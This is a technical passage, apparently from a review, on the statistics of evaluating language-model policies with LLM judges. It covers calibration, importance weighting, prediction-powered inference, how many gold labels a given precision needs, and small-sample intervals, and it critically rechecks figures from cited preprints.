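The coverage figures leave out the unhelpful policy because the calibration map does not transport to it. Landesberg and Narayan state this, but "about 95%" therefore describes only intervals for policies on which the map works. If the intervals for the unhelpful policy never contained its true value, average coverage over the four target policies would be about 71%.

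The true values are also averages over the same 4,961 prompts that the samples are drawn from. A sample of 2,500 contains about half of them, so its errors are smaller than they would be for new prompts. This may explain why bootstrap coverage reached 97% to 99% at that sample size.

The preprint gives different coverage figures for the calibrated direct method. Coverage is 85% to 86% in the main results table, similar to the jackknife results, and 95% with the bootstrap in another table. The documentation for the researchers' software package, *CJE*, describes a "corrected rerun" of all 25 combinations of sample size and gold share, in which coverage was 93.9% without length and 95.6% with it.

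### Ranking the policies

The next table shows results for seven of the estimators, averaged over all sample sizes and gold shares. The typical error is the root mean square error after subtracting an allowance for noise in the gold mean. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty when the interval misses the truth, so lower is better. Typical error, coverage and interval score leave out the unhelpful policy, but the ranking includes it.

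| Estimator | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, raw scores | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% | 2.96 |
| Direct, calibrated | 91.8% | 0.022 | 85.0% | 0.054 |
| Direct, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 | 86.1% | 0.057 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 38.3% | 0.160 | 98.3% | 0.738 |
| Importance sampling, smoothed weights | 47.1% | 0.025 | 99.1% | 0.573 |
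| Doubly robust, unsmoothed weights | 78.3% | 0.046 | 99.2% | 0.220 |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights, with length | 94.1% | 0.026 | 99.3% | 0.140 |

Calibration reduced the typical error by about 70% but improved the ranking much less. Raw scores already ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly, and the one-stage map added less than a percentage point. An increasing map turns higher scores into higher expected labels, so it seldom changes the order of two policies. Adding length improved the ranking more because it can change that order.

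The unhelpful policy makes the ranking task easier, because it appears in four of the ten pairs and its responses are far worse than the others. An estimator that ordered those four pairs correctly and guessed the other six would score 70% on average. If the best direct estimator and the raw scores both ordered those four correctly, their overall accuracies of 94.4% and 90.9% correspond to about 91% and 85% on the other six. One of those six compares base with its clone, and their true values are almost equal, so which one is recorded as better is largely chance.

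The data in Sood show the same pattern for individual prompts. In 49 comparisons between a base response and another policy's response to the same prompt, the judge gave tied scores in 23 (47%). In 22 of the remaining 26, the response it scored higher also had the higher gold score. These 22 were all 18 of the untied comparisons that involved the unhelpful policy and four of the other eight.

In the best case that Landesberg and Narayan report, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly, using all the prompts and gold labels on 5% of the base responses. The judge scores and the small gold sample cost $4.05, while labelling every response from all five policies with GPT-5 would have cost $55. Because every repetition uses all the prompts, the repetitions differ only in which responses received gold labels, so the 99% does not measure how well the ranking would hold on new prompts. The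 $4.05 also excludes the transport audits. At the same prices, 200 audit labels for each of the four target policies would raise it to about $5.80, still less than an eighth of the cost of labelling everything.

### Why 98% coverage was useless

Self-normalised importance sampling had a coverage of 98.3% because its intervals were very wide. An interval spanning the whole scale from 0 to 1 would have had even higher coverage. The interval score of 0.738 means that the intervals were at most 0.74 wide on average. An interval of that width centred on 0.75 extends from about 0.38 to beyond the top of the scale, so it contains the true values of all the ordinary policies and can't be used to distinguish them.

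The width came from extreme weights. The premium policy's raw weights spanned about 130 orders of magnitude. For every policy except the clone, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size, so even the full log was equivalent to fewer than 50 equally weighted responses.

Smoothing the weights cut the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, but the ranking of policies was still no better than chance. Smoothing probably made the weights nearly equal, so every policy's estimate was close to the base policy's average. Estimates like these have small errors for policies that resemble the base policy, and the error measure excludes the one policy that doesn't.

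A rough calculation supports this explanation. After smoothing, the unhelpful policy had an effective sample size of 84.6%, so its weights had a standard deviation of 0.43. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted average of the calibrated scores can differ from their plain average by at most 0.43 times their standard deviation. Gold scores had a standard deviation of 0.227 in the public sample, and calibrated scores vary less. The estimate for the unhelpful policy therefore could not be more than about 0.10 below the base policy's average, although the policy's true value was several tenths below that average.

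The benchmark can't separate the effects of faulty log probabilities from those of poor overlap. The clone's results show that the recorded probabilities were wrong to some extent. Its effective sample size was 26% instead of 100%, and its measured overlap was 79.6% instead of the 90% expected by construction.

A simulation by Landesberg and Narayan shows that poor overlap alone would be enough to make importance sampling inaccurate. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens and used exact weights. For medium and large differences between the policies, the typical error of importance sampling grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5 as the sequences got longer, while that of the direct method stayed near 0.01. The reward depended only on the first token, so every later token made the weights noisier without adding information. Real rewards depend on the whole response, but the response's weight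 is still a product over all its tokens.

The best doubly robust estimator ranked policies about as well as the best direct one, but its interval score was more than twice as high. As explained earlier, this estimator nearly reduces to the direct method, so the logged data added mainly noise.

### The policy on which calibration failed

With gold labels on 25% of responses, the map fitted on base responses passed the audit for the clone, the premium policy and the parallel-universe prompt. For the unhelpful policy, the mean residual was −0.31, so the map overstated the policy's value by about a third of the scale. The base policy rarely wrote bad responses, so there were few gold labels at low scores. An isotonic map is flat below the lowest calibrated score, which probably contributed to the error.

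The preprint says that this bias left the ranking intact because the policy's corrected value of about 0.48 was still well below the others' 0.75. But if 0.48 were the corrected value, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79, and the map would have ranked the unhelpful policy first. More likely, 0.48 was the uncorrected estimate and the corrected value was about 0.17. The public sample also supports the lower value, since the unhelpful policy's gold scores averaged 0.645 below the base policy's on 20 prompts.

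Other summary figures in the preprint vary too. For example, it gives calibration's share of the variance as either 0% or about 30% when every response has a gold label. The 30% figure comes from an estimator that still fits a map even though it no longer needs one. These discrepancies don't affect the main comparison between methods, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact values.

### Code generation with unit tests as gold labels

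A second experiment replaced GPT-5 with an objective gold label. It used 257 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark and counted a solution as good if it passed its unit tests. GPT-4o mini judged how likely each solution was to pass. The researchers fitted the map on solutions that GPT-4o wrote with a standard prompt, 87.4% of which passed.

| Target policy | True pass rate | Mean residual | Calibrated estimate (truth minus residual) |
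|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.280 | 84.0% |

Both policies failed the audit. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the first failure to GPT-4o mini judging its own solutions, and they sensibly advise against using a model as its own judge without an audit. A simpler possible explanation is that the judge could hardly distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Its Youden's index on code was only 0.05 in the preprint, and the calibrated estimate for GPT-4o mini equals the base policy's pass rate, as if the judge had detected no difference between them. A judge this weak would miss a drop of 6.5 percentage points in any model's pass rate. The experiment would need a second judge to show whether a preference for its own solutions contributed.

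The two policies that passed the audit were GPT-4o with an expert prompt and GPT-4o with a minimal prompt. Their pass rates were 87.2% and 87.4%, almost the same as the base policy's. The next table gives the typical error for these two policies. The last column is the standard error of a simple average of the base policy's gold labels, assuming the solutions are independent.

| Gold labels | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores | Average of the gold labels alone |
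|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| 97 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 244 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 487 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 974 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The preprint reports that calibration reduced the error of raw scores by 18% to 84%. But assuming that each new policy had the base policy's pass rate would have been nearly as accurate, without any judge. The experiment shows that the audit can detect large failures, though it provides little evidence that calibrated scores can measure a real difference between policies.

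### Calibration compared with Rogan–Gladen

In a third experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared their calibrated estimator with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had a mean Youden's index of 0.41. Both methods used the same number of gold labels. Rogan–Gladen needs a binary verdict, so they tried five thresholds for the judge's score and kept the best.

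Both methods had adequate coverage, 96.4% for calibration and 98.9% for Rogan–Gladen. The calibrated intervals extended 0.015 to either side of the estimate, compared with 0.136 for Rogan–Gladen. The typical error was 0.004 for calibration and 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen.

A judge this weak puts Rogan–Gladen at a disadvantage, but a fifteenfold difference in error is surprisingly large. With evenly split votes, equal sensitivity and specificity, and plentiful judge scores, Rogan–Gladen's standard error should be about 2.4 times (1/0.41) that of regression on the binary verdict. Using the full score instead of the verdict could reduce regression's error further. In a related test by the same researchers, the errors were 0.009 and 0.032, and that ratio of about 3.6 is probably a better guide to the usual advantage.

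That test also included the shifts described earlier, under which Rogan–Gladen stayed nearly unbiased and the calibration map was off by up to 0.14. The map's bias grew in proportion to the mismatch in the share of wins. If errors were otherwise the same as without a shift, Rogan–Gladen would become more accurate than the map once the gold sample's share of wins was wrong by more than four or five percentage points.

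### What the software offers now

The researchers' own software has moved away from estimating from logs. An early release by Landesberg and Narayan recommended a weighted combination of several doubly robust estimators "for production" when the data combined a log with fresh responses. The current *CJE* package evaluates only responses that each policy has generated itself. Its documentation refers anyone who wants to reweight another policy's log to a frozen older version.

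The package now also has stricter rules for reusing a calibration map. The preprint allows evaluators to postpone the audit for exploratory work, but the current software labels an estimate "borrowed calibration" if the policy has no gold labels of its own. It does not declare a winner from such an estimate, even if the interval for the difference excludes zero. The documentation recommends at least 20 randomly chosen gold labels for each policy.

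Sood's analysis is independent, but it reuses the researchers' released scores rather than repeating the experiment. The developers have since tested the software with physicians' grades from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, overstated the rate of physician approval by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. With 5% of the physicians' labels, the calibrated estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the rate calculated from all the labels. Five percent of the 29,511 records is about 1,480 labels, and a simple average of that many independent labels would have a standard error of at most 1.3 points. The test used a single random selection of labels, so it cannot estimate coverage.

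## How many gold labels a given precision needs

Labelling a fixed share of responses, such as the 5% in the HealthBench test, can give a wide or narrow interval, depending on the number of responses and the quality of the judge. An evaluator can instead choose the precision and calculate how many gold labels it requires. The calculations below assume fresh responses from the target policy, a random gold sample, and enough labels for the normal approximation. A weighted log requires more labels, as shown earlier.

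### The planning formula

Without a judge, a 95% interval of ±h requires

n* = 1.96²σ²/h²

gold labels, where σ² is the variance of a single label. In the running example, σ² is 0.2496 under the target policy, so an interval of ±0.03 requires 1,066 labels. To test whether the policy's value differs from a fixed standard, the evaluator replaces h with Δ, the difference to detect, and 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which gives 80% power. Suppose the standard is the logging policy's value of 0.58, known from long use. The target policy's value is lower by 0.06, and n* is 545.

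A judge can reduce this number. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, plans studies around the estimator of Robins and colleagues, which predicts every gold label and corrects the average with a random gold sample. Let m be the number of gold labels and N the number of judged responses, now including those with gold labels. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the prediction and the gold label. The variance is

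Var = (σ²/N) × [1 + (1 − ρ²)(1 − e)/e], where e = m/N.

The 1 in the brackets is the variance that would remain if all N responses had gold labels, and the rest is the price of the missing ones. Substituting m/N for e and rearranging gives

Var = σ² × [ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/m].

The predictable part of the variation averages out over all N responses, while the unpredictable part averages out over only m. To match the precision of n* gold labels, the evaluator sets this variance equal to σ²/n* and solves for m:

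m = N(1 − ρ²)/(N/n* − ρ²)

As N grows, m falls towards n*(1 − ρ²). No number of judge scores can lower it further.

In Kim's example, the evaluator wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has a judge with ρ² = 0.7. With 2,000 judged responses, the formula gives 600/9.3, which rounds up to 65 ratings. If the budget allows 100 ratings, 400 judged responses are enough. The table applies the formula to other judges, again for n* = 200.

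| ρ² | Gold labels needed, N = 2,000 | Gold labels needed, N unlimited | Labels that each gold label is worth, N unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 186 | 184 | 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 154 | 150 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 106 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 65 | 60 | 3.33 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 20 | 10 |

More judge scores help little unless the judge is good. In Kim's comparison for n* = 100, doubling the judged responses from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 33 to 25 when ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when ρ² is 0.1.

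The evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot sample, and Kim warns that an overestimate leaves the study with too few labels. This can happen when the pilot sample comes from a policy other than the target. In the running example, ρ² is 0.25 on the log but only 0.08 under the target policy. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 judged responses and needs the precision that 545 gold labels alone would give. Using ρ² from the log, they would collect 413 gold labels instead of the 503 required, and the test would have about 72% power instead of 80%. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low ρ² or checking a range of plausible values.

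### Why percentage agreement misleads

The judge in the running example agrees with the experts on 64% of the target policy's responses, but it saves only 8% of the gold labels. Because 52% of these responses are good, even a judge that passed everything would agree with the experts 52% of the time, and it would save no labels.

A judge can agree with the gold labels on most responses and still have zero correlation with them. Suppose 95% of a policy's responses are good and the judge passes a random 95% of them without reading any. It matches the gold label on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of responses, and its bias is zero, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with the gold labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an unbiased judge with zero correlation can exist at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

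For binary labels and verdicts, the evaluator can calculate ρ² from the judge's Youden's index J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), the share of good responses V, and the pass rate p. The covariance between label and verdict is J × V(1 − V), so

ρ² = J² × V(1 − V)/[p(1 − p)].

In the running example, ρ² is 0.071 × 0.2496/0.2176, or about 0.08. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² always lies between 4V(1 − V)J² and |J|. In their experiments, the savings were usually much closer to the lower limit.

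The formula also shows why judges save few labels when the outcome is rare. A safety judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and clears 90% of harmless ones agrees with the experts 90% of the time, whatever the share of harmful responses. Its ρ² is 0.64 if half of the responses are harmful and 0.39 if 10% are. If 1% are, ρ² is 0.07, because most of the flagged responses are then false alarms.

### Power analysis and comparisons between policies

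Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give similar formulas for medical and biological studies that use PPI++. They count only the responses without gold labels in N, so their formula looks different:

m = ½ × [n* − N + √((n* − N)² + 4Nn*(1 − ρ²))]

Both versions give the same answer for the same study. By their rule of thumb, a judge reduces the number of gold labels required by a fraction ρ² when predictions are plentiful. In their simulations, most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 20 unlabelled cases per labelled case.

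They tried the formula on three data sets, aiming for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Study | Labels without predictions | Unlabelled cases | ρ² of the predictions | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of two pancreatic cell types | 785 | 500 | 0.14 to 0.98 | 740 to 306 |
| Mean blood pressure | 187 | 2,000 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 149 to 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 1,334 | 10,000 | below 0.05 | 1,296 to 1,310 |

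The best cell classifier had a ρ² of 0.98 but saved only 61% of the labels, because there were 500 unlabelled cells to average over. The melanoma classifiers saved at most 3%, although the best had an AUC of 0.83. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, so even a classifier that ranks images well explains little of the variation in the labels. When the researchers drew samples of the planned sizes from held-out data, the tests had 81% to 87% power.

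The formulas matched simulated power closely in most settings. They were least accurate with fewer than about 25 labels, though still usable. With 20 labels and a very accurate classifier of binary outcomes, they overstated power by about 10%, so the 20 to 22 labels given for ρ² = 0.90 in the earlier table are approximate.

Comparing two policies takes more labels than comparing one policy with a fixed standard, because both values are uncertain. With independent samples, a difference of Δ and plentiful judge scores, each policy needs

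m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ_A²(1 − ρ_A²) + σ_B²(1 − ρ_B²)]/Δ²

gold labels. Detecting the difference of 0.06 between the running example's policies takes 897 labels per policy with the judge and 1,076 without it.

If both policies answer the same prompts, the evaluator can label both answers to each prompt and analyse the differences. This removes variation the two answers share, such as that caused by the prompt's difficulty. It can also make the judge less useful, because its usefulness now depends on how well the difference in its scores predicts the difference in gold labels.

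*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* derives this effect for a judge with the same error rates on both versions of an agent. Let r be the correlation between the two versions' outcomes on the same task, and r_ε the correlation between the judge's errors on them. The judge helps less with the comparison than with a single version's score if (1 − r)/(1 − r_ε) is below 1. For example, if ρ² is 0.5 for each version, r is 0.6 and r_ε is 0.2, the ratio is 0.5 and ρ² for the difference falls to 0.33. Pairing still reduces the variance of the gold differences by 60%, so the paired design needs far fewer labels overall.

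Dorner and colleagues point out that, with many models, choosing the best weight on the judge separately for each pair gives each model several slightly different estimates, and the pairwise results may not form a consistent ranking.

### A judge weaker than the model it grades

Evaluators most need judges for new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this case a judge can at most halve the number of gold labels needed. They assume binary gold labels and verdicts and a randomly chosen gold sample. Under these assumptions, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight, so a gold label used with the judge is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) gold labels used without it, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and gold labels. They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least 50%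 of the time but no more often than the model's answers are good.

Their proof checks the possible maxima one by one, but a shorter argument works for any judge whose verdicts correlate positively with the gold labels. Let e be the share of bad answers, g the share that the judge fails, and h the share that is both bad and failed. The judge disagrees with the gold labels on a share e + g − 2h. By assumption, this is at least e, so h is at most g/2. Since h also can't exceed e, the covariance h − eg is at most g(½ − e) and at most e(1 − g). Therefore

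ρ² = (h − eg)²/[e(1 − e)g(1 − g)] ≤ (½ − e)/(1 − e) = 1 − 1/(2V).

A gold label used with the judge is therefore worth at most 2V gold labels used alone, which is always below 2. For example, suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge is wrong on at least 100 of the 1,000. The most useful such judge rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Its ρ² is 0.44, and each gold label is worth 1.8.

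The experiments used models released in 2024 or earlier. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where the judge's own answers replaced the answer key, each gold label was worth less than two, and often much less, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert preferences as gold labels, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it. The theorem also holds for newer judges, because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

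The limit of two also leaves several ways to do better:

- A judge may be more accurate than the model. If it makes a third as many errors as the model, the limit for PPI++ rises from 2 to 6. This could apply to cheap models that companies deploy to save money.
- Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and a specialised judge with plenty of training data may also be more accurate than the model.
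- A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics. Dorner and colleagues looked for this across the 57 subjects of MMLU. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, no subject exceeded a factor of two.

A judge that reports probabilities instead of verdicts helps somewhat, but the same limit provably holds for PPI++ if the calibrated probabilities are no more accurate than the model being evaluated. When Llama 3.1 405B judged with probabilities on MMLU, the gain stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

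The theorem also covers only unbiased estimators that assume nothing about the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimation by constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the values within set limits that best fit the data. Correct limits add information and can further reduce the number of gold labels needed. But limits taken from another model can be wrong in the same way that made shared error rates fail in Fiedler's tests.

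### Labelling some groups more than others

An evaluator can save labels by checking more responses where the judge is unreliable. The best labelling rate for each group is proportional to the standard deviation of its residuals. Kim motivates this approach with a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation.

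If two groups of 500 responses have ρ² = 0.8 and ρ² = 0.3, matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 33 ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. By the same formula, labelling both groups at the same rate would take 102. A poor split can take many more. Labelling 30% of the first group and 9% of the second gives the same precision but takes 195 ratings.

Kim found savings of up to 12.9% over uniform labelling when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. The savings are small because the best labelling rates depend on the square root of 1 − ρ², so even a large difference in ρ² changes them only moderately. In the running example, ρ² is 0.34 for short responses and 0.05 for long ones, and the best split of labels between them would save less than 1%. On the log, targeted labelling cut the number of labels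 by about three quarters because the weights of short and long responses differed by a factor of 16.

### Dividing a budget between judge scores and gold labels

If the evaluator can also choose how many responses to judge, prices matter. Landesberg and Narayan split the variance into σ_eval²/N, which falls with more judge scores, and σ_cal²/m, which falls with more gold labels. Let c_S be the price of a judge score and c_Y the price of a gold label. The evaluator has the best split when another dollar reduces the variance equally in either place:

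σ_eval²/(c_S N²) = σ_cal²/(c_Y m²)

Solving for the share of responses with gold labels gives the square-root rule:

m/N = √(c_S/c_Y) × √(σ_cal²/σ_eval²)

In the planning formula, σ_eval² is ρ²σ² and σ_cal² is (1 − ρ²)σ², so the second factor becomes √((1 − ρ²)/ρ²). If gold labels become four times as expensive, the best share of judged responses to label halves. If the rule gives a share above 1, the evaluator should label every judged response.

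The budget is split best when the gold sample's share of the variance equals its share of the spending. Landesberg and Narayan apply this check to their chatbot benchmark, in which a judge score cost about 6.4% as much as a GPT-5 label. With 1,000 prompts and 50 gold labels, the gold sample accounted for about 90% of the variance but only 44% of the spending. The ratio σ_cal²/σ_eval² was (0.90 × 50)/(0.10 × 1,000) = 0.45, so the best share of prompts to label was √0.064 × √0.45, or about 17%, rather than the 5% they used. For the same money, they could have judged about 490 prompts and bought 83 gold labels, which would have reduced the variance by a quarter. They say they chose the 5% share deliberately because it was cheap and already ranked the policies well.

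Even 17% may be too low. The 90% figure comes from the preprint's variance estimates, which seem to understate σ_cal² because the preprint's jackknife intervals were far too narrow with 5% gold labels. The correlation of 0.39 that Sood found in the public sample also implies a higher share, since it gives a ρ² of 0.15 and a best share of about 60%.

The square-root rule assumes that the judge is worth using at all. Comparing the best split with spending the whole budget on gold labels shows that the judge lowers the variance only if

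c_S/c_Y < (1 − √(1 − ρ²))²/ρ².

For ρ² = 0.5, a judge score must cost less than 17% of the price of a gold label. For the weak judge in the running example, the limit is about 2%. Gold labels from experts at a few dollars each would easily meet this condition, but gold labels from GPT-5 at the benchmark's prices would not.

### Several policies

One calibration map can serve several policies. Judging the responses of P policies to the same N prompts multiplies the judging cost by P but leaves the cost of the gold sample unchanged. Landesberg and Narayan show that the best ratio of gold labels to prompts then grows with √P. In their worked case, it would rise from 17% for one policy to 38% for five. A shared map can also help with rankings, because its sampling errors largely cancel when comparing policies with similar judge scores.

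These savings depend on the map transporting to every policy, and checking this takes more gold labels. Suppose the evaluator in the running example wants to assess four new policies like the target policy, each with the precision of 545 gold labels. Labelling each policy's own responses takes 4 × 503 = 2,012 labels. Using 503 labels from the logging policy plus 100 audit labels for each new policy takes 903, but an audit of that size misses the map's error more than half the time. An audit with 80% power, adjusted for four tests, needs 324 labels per policy, which brings the total to 1,799. This saves about a tenth of the labels, and any policy that fails the audit still has no valid interval.

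Adding each policy's mean residual to its estimate gives a valid interval, but the interval's width depends mainly on that policy's own labels. The total number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to P, whatever the size of the original gold sample. A better judge reduces the number each policy needs. With ρ² = 0.7 under every policy, about 164 labels each would match the precision of 545, and the evaluator could use the same labels for the audit.

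### When human raters disagree

Kim's formulas assume a single human rating per response and do not deal with unreliable raters. If raters disagree, the evaluator has to choose between rating more responses once and rating fewer responses several times. Let σ_b² be the variance between responses in their average rating, and σ_w² the variance between ratings of the same response. With k independent ratings for each of m responses, the variance of the overall mean is

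Var = (σ_b² + σ_w²/k)/m.

For a fixed number of ratings, one per response is best, because each new response reduces both parts of the variance. If the two parts are equal and the budget covers 600 ratings, rating 200 responses three times each gives twice the variance of rating 600 responses once each.

Repeated ratings make more sense when new test cases are expensive. If a case costs c_C to prepare and each rating costs c_R, the best number of ratings is

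k = √((c_C/c_R) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)).

If the variances are equal and a case costs four times as much as a rating, this gives two ratings per case. A judge also weakens the argument for single ratings, because it can predict differences between responses but not chance differences between raters. In the 600-rating example, if the judge explains 80% of σ_b² and judge scores are plentiful, collecting three ratings per case instead of one increases the variance by a third rather than doubling it.

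Disagreement also limits how many ratings any judge can save. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that even a highly accurate judge can't perfectly reproduce individual human judgments, because human preferences are noisy. With one rating per response, a judge that predicted every response's average rating exactly would have a ρ² of σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). If the two variances are equal, this is 0.5, so even this judge could only halve the number of ratings. With the same equal variances, the judge that explains 80% of σ_b² has a ρ² of 0.4 against a single rating and 0.6 against the average of three, so an evaluator should measure ρ² with the same number of ratings per response as in the main study.

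These calculations assume that the gold label is the average rating and that many raters share the work. If one person rates everything, their leniency or severity does not average out, however many responses they rate. Using a majority vote instead of the average changes the quantity we estimate. If every response pleases 70% of users, the mean rating is 0.70, but the expected majority vote is 0.78 for three users and nearly 1 for a very large panel.

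Evaluators who want to know how opinions on each response are distributed need repeated ratings. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested whether a panel of LLM judges could supply that distribution instead. They used three language-inference tasks from ChaosNLI, a data set with many human labels for each item, and compared the shares of judges and humans choosing each label. The 32 judges' shares were about as accurate as those from 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per item. The judges tended to make the same errors, which averaging can't remove, so Li and colleagues estimate that a panel with any number of similar judges added would match at most 2.4 to 4.0 human labels per item.

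## Bounds that hold with few gold labels or none

The planning formulas assume that the mean residual in the gold sample is approximately normal and that the evaluator can estimate its spread. Both assumptions are reasonable with a few hundred ordinary labels, but they can fail with 20 labels, rare errors or large importance weights, which makes the interval too narrow. A guarantee in these cases requires a more conservative inequality and more gold labels. With no gold labels, the evaluator has to assume a bound on the judge's error.

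### Where the normal approximation fails

A small gold sample can miss a rare outcome. If 1% of responses are harmful, 86% of random samples of 15 contain none. The mean and standard deviation of the harm labels in those samples are both zero, so the normal confidence interval has no width.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates small evaluations to choose default methods for evalstats, an open-source Python package. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for the mean of pass-or-fail labels when no judge is used.

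| Interval | 15 labels | Average over 15 to 100 labels | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69% | 83% | 17% |
| Student's t | 72% | 84% | 17% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 83% | 17% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The Wilson interval tests each candidate proportion using the variance that proportion implies instead of the sample variance. Clopper–Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the harmful share is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. An evaluator therefore needs 59 responses, all harmless, to conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below 5%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%.

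Corrected estimates have the same weakness. If the judge agrees with the experts on all 30 gold labels, every residual is zero and the PPI correction is exactly 0, as it would be for a perfect judge. But a judge that is wrong on 9.5% of responses has a 5% chance of agreeing 30 times in a row. For such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the gold sample, one with an error in each direction. With 30 real labels, the correction then becomes about 0 ± 0.09.

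Large weights make the problem worse. Suppose only 2% of the running example's log consisted of long responses, each with a weight of 40. A random gold sample of 50 rows would contain no long responses 36% of the time. The weighted correction would then be close to zero, and with a very large log the interval would be roughly 0.68 ± 0.03, far above the true value of 0.52.

### When a judge helps in a small sample

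The guarantee that PPI++ is never worse than the gold labels alone holds only in large samples. In small ones, the error in estimating the weight λ can cost more precision than the judge adds. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated this cost exactly for an unlimited supply of judge scores. If scores and labels are jointly normal, the variance with m gold labels is

Var = (σ²/m) × [1 + (1 − (k − 2)ρ²)/(k − 1)]

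with σ² and ρ as in the planning formula. If the same labels serve to choose λ and to compute the estimate, k is m. With cross-fitting, where each half of the sample supplies the λ for the other half, k is m/2. The judge improves the estimate only if ρ² is greater than 1/(k − 2).

| Gold labels | Minimum ρ², same labels for both steps | Minimum ρ², cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
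| 20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Mani and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the variance of cross-fitted PPI++ that holds under any distribution. By this formula, the judge starts to help at 28 gold labels in the running example, where ρ² is 0.08. It lowers the variance by 1% with 30 labels and by 6% with 100, and the large-sample limit is 8%.

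Using the same labels for both steps looks better in the table, but it makes the usual interval too narrow. The standard formula subtracts the judge's estimated contribution from the variance and ignores the error in λ. The resulting variance estimate is always below the estimated variance of the gold labels alone, even if the judge's scores are random. With 20 labels and random scores, the actual variance of cross-fitted PPI++ is 11% higher than that of the gold labels alone.

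Mani and colleagues confirmed the problem on protein data with predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. The correlation between predictions and labels was 0.81. With 20 labels, intervals that reused the labels to choose λ had 87% coverage instead of 95%, while cross-fitted intervals did about as well as those from gold labels alone. Cross-fitting began to improve the estimate itself only at about 20 labels, whereas the formula for normal data gives 8, so the formula can be too optimistic for other kinds of data.

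Arawjo stabilises λ without splitting the labels. It draws 800 resamples of the gold sample and computes λ in each. The target is the share of resamples in which λ is at least 0.5. The procedure then averages the original λ and this target, giving the original a weight of m/(m + 20). Finally, it adds the sampling variance of λ to the variance of the estimate.

Arawjo built this adjustment into corrected versions of nine common tests, including t-tests, analysis of variance and rank tests such as Wilcoxon's. Arawjo ran each test on 2,046 simulated scenarios with no true difference, varying the judge's bias and noise, the sample size and the number of gold labels. With random labelling, all nine kept their false positive rates close to 5%, while ordinary tests on raw judge scores often had much higher rates. Several corrected tests, especially those for independent groups, rejected the null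 hypothesis too often when labelling was not random. These simulations support the tests under similar conditions but do not prove a bound for every distribution.

In a demonstration with real data, six LLM judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed well with those of trained raters (weighted kappa = 0.66). The judges' scores differed significantly between topics in an ordinary test (p = 0.0002), but the raters' own scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31, and it rejected the hypothesis of no difference in 5% of 300 random choices of labels.

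The package reports no corrected results below 15 gold labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition. At ρ² = 0.4, the judge made the gold sample worth about 1.5 times its size. At ρ² = 0.2, the gain could be as low as 6%, so Arawjo advises against using a judge with ρ² below 0.2. Even a factor of 1.5 can be a small gain in absolute terms, since adding 300 judge scores to 30 human labels at ρ² = 0.4 is worth only about 17 more human labels.

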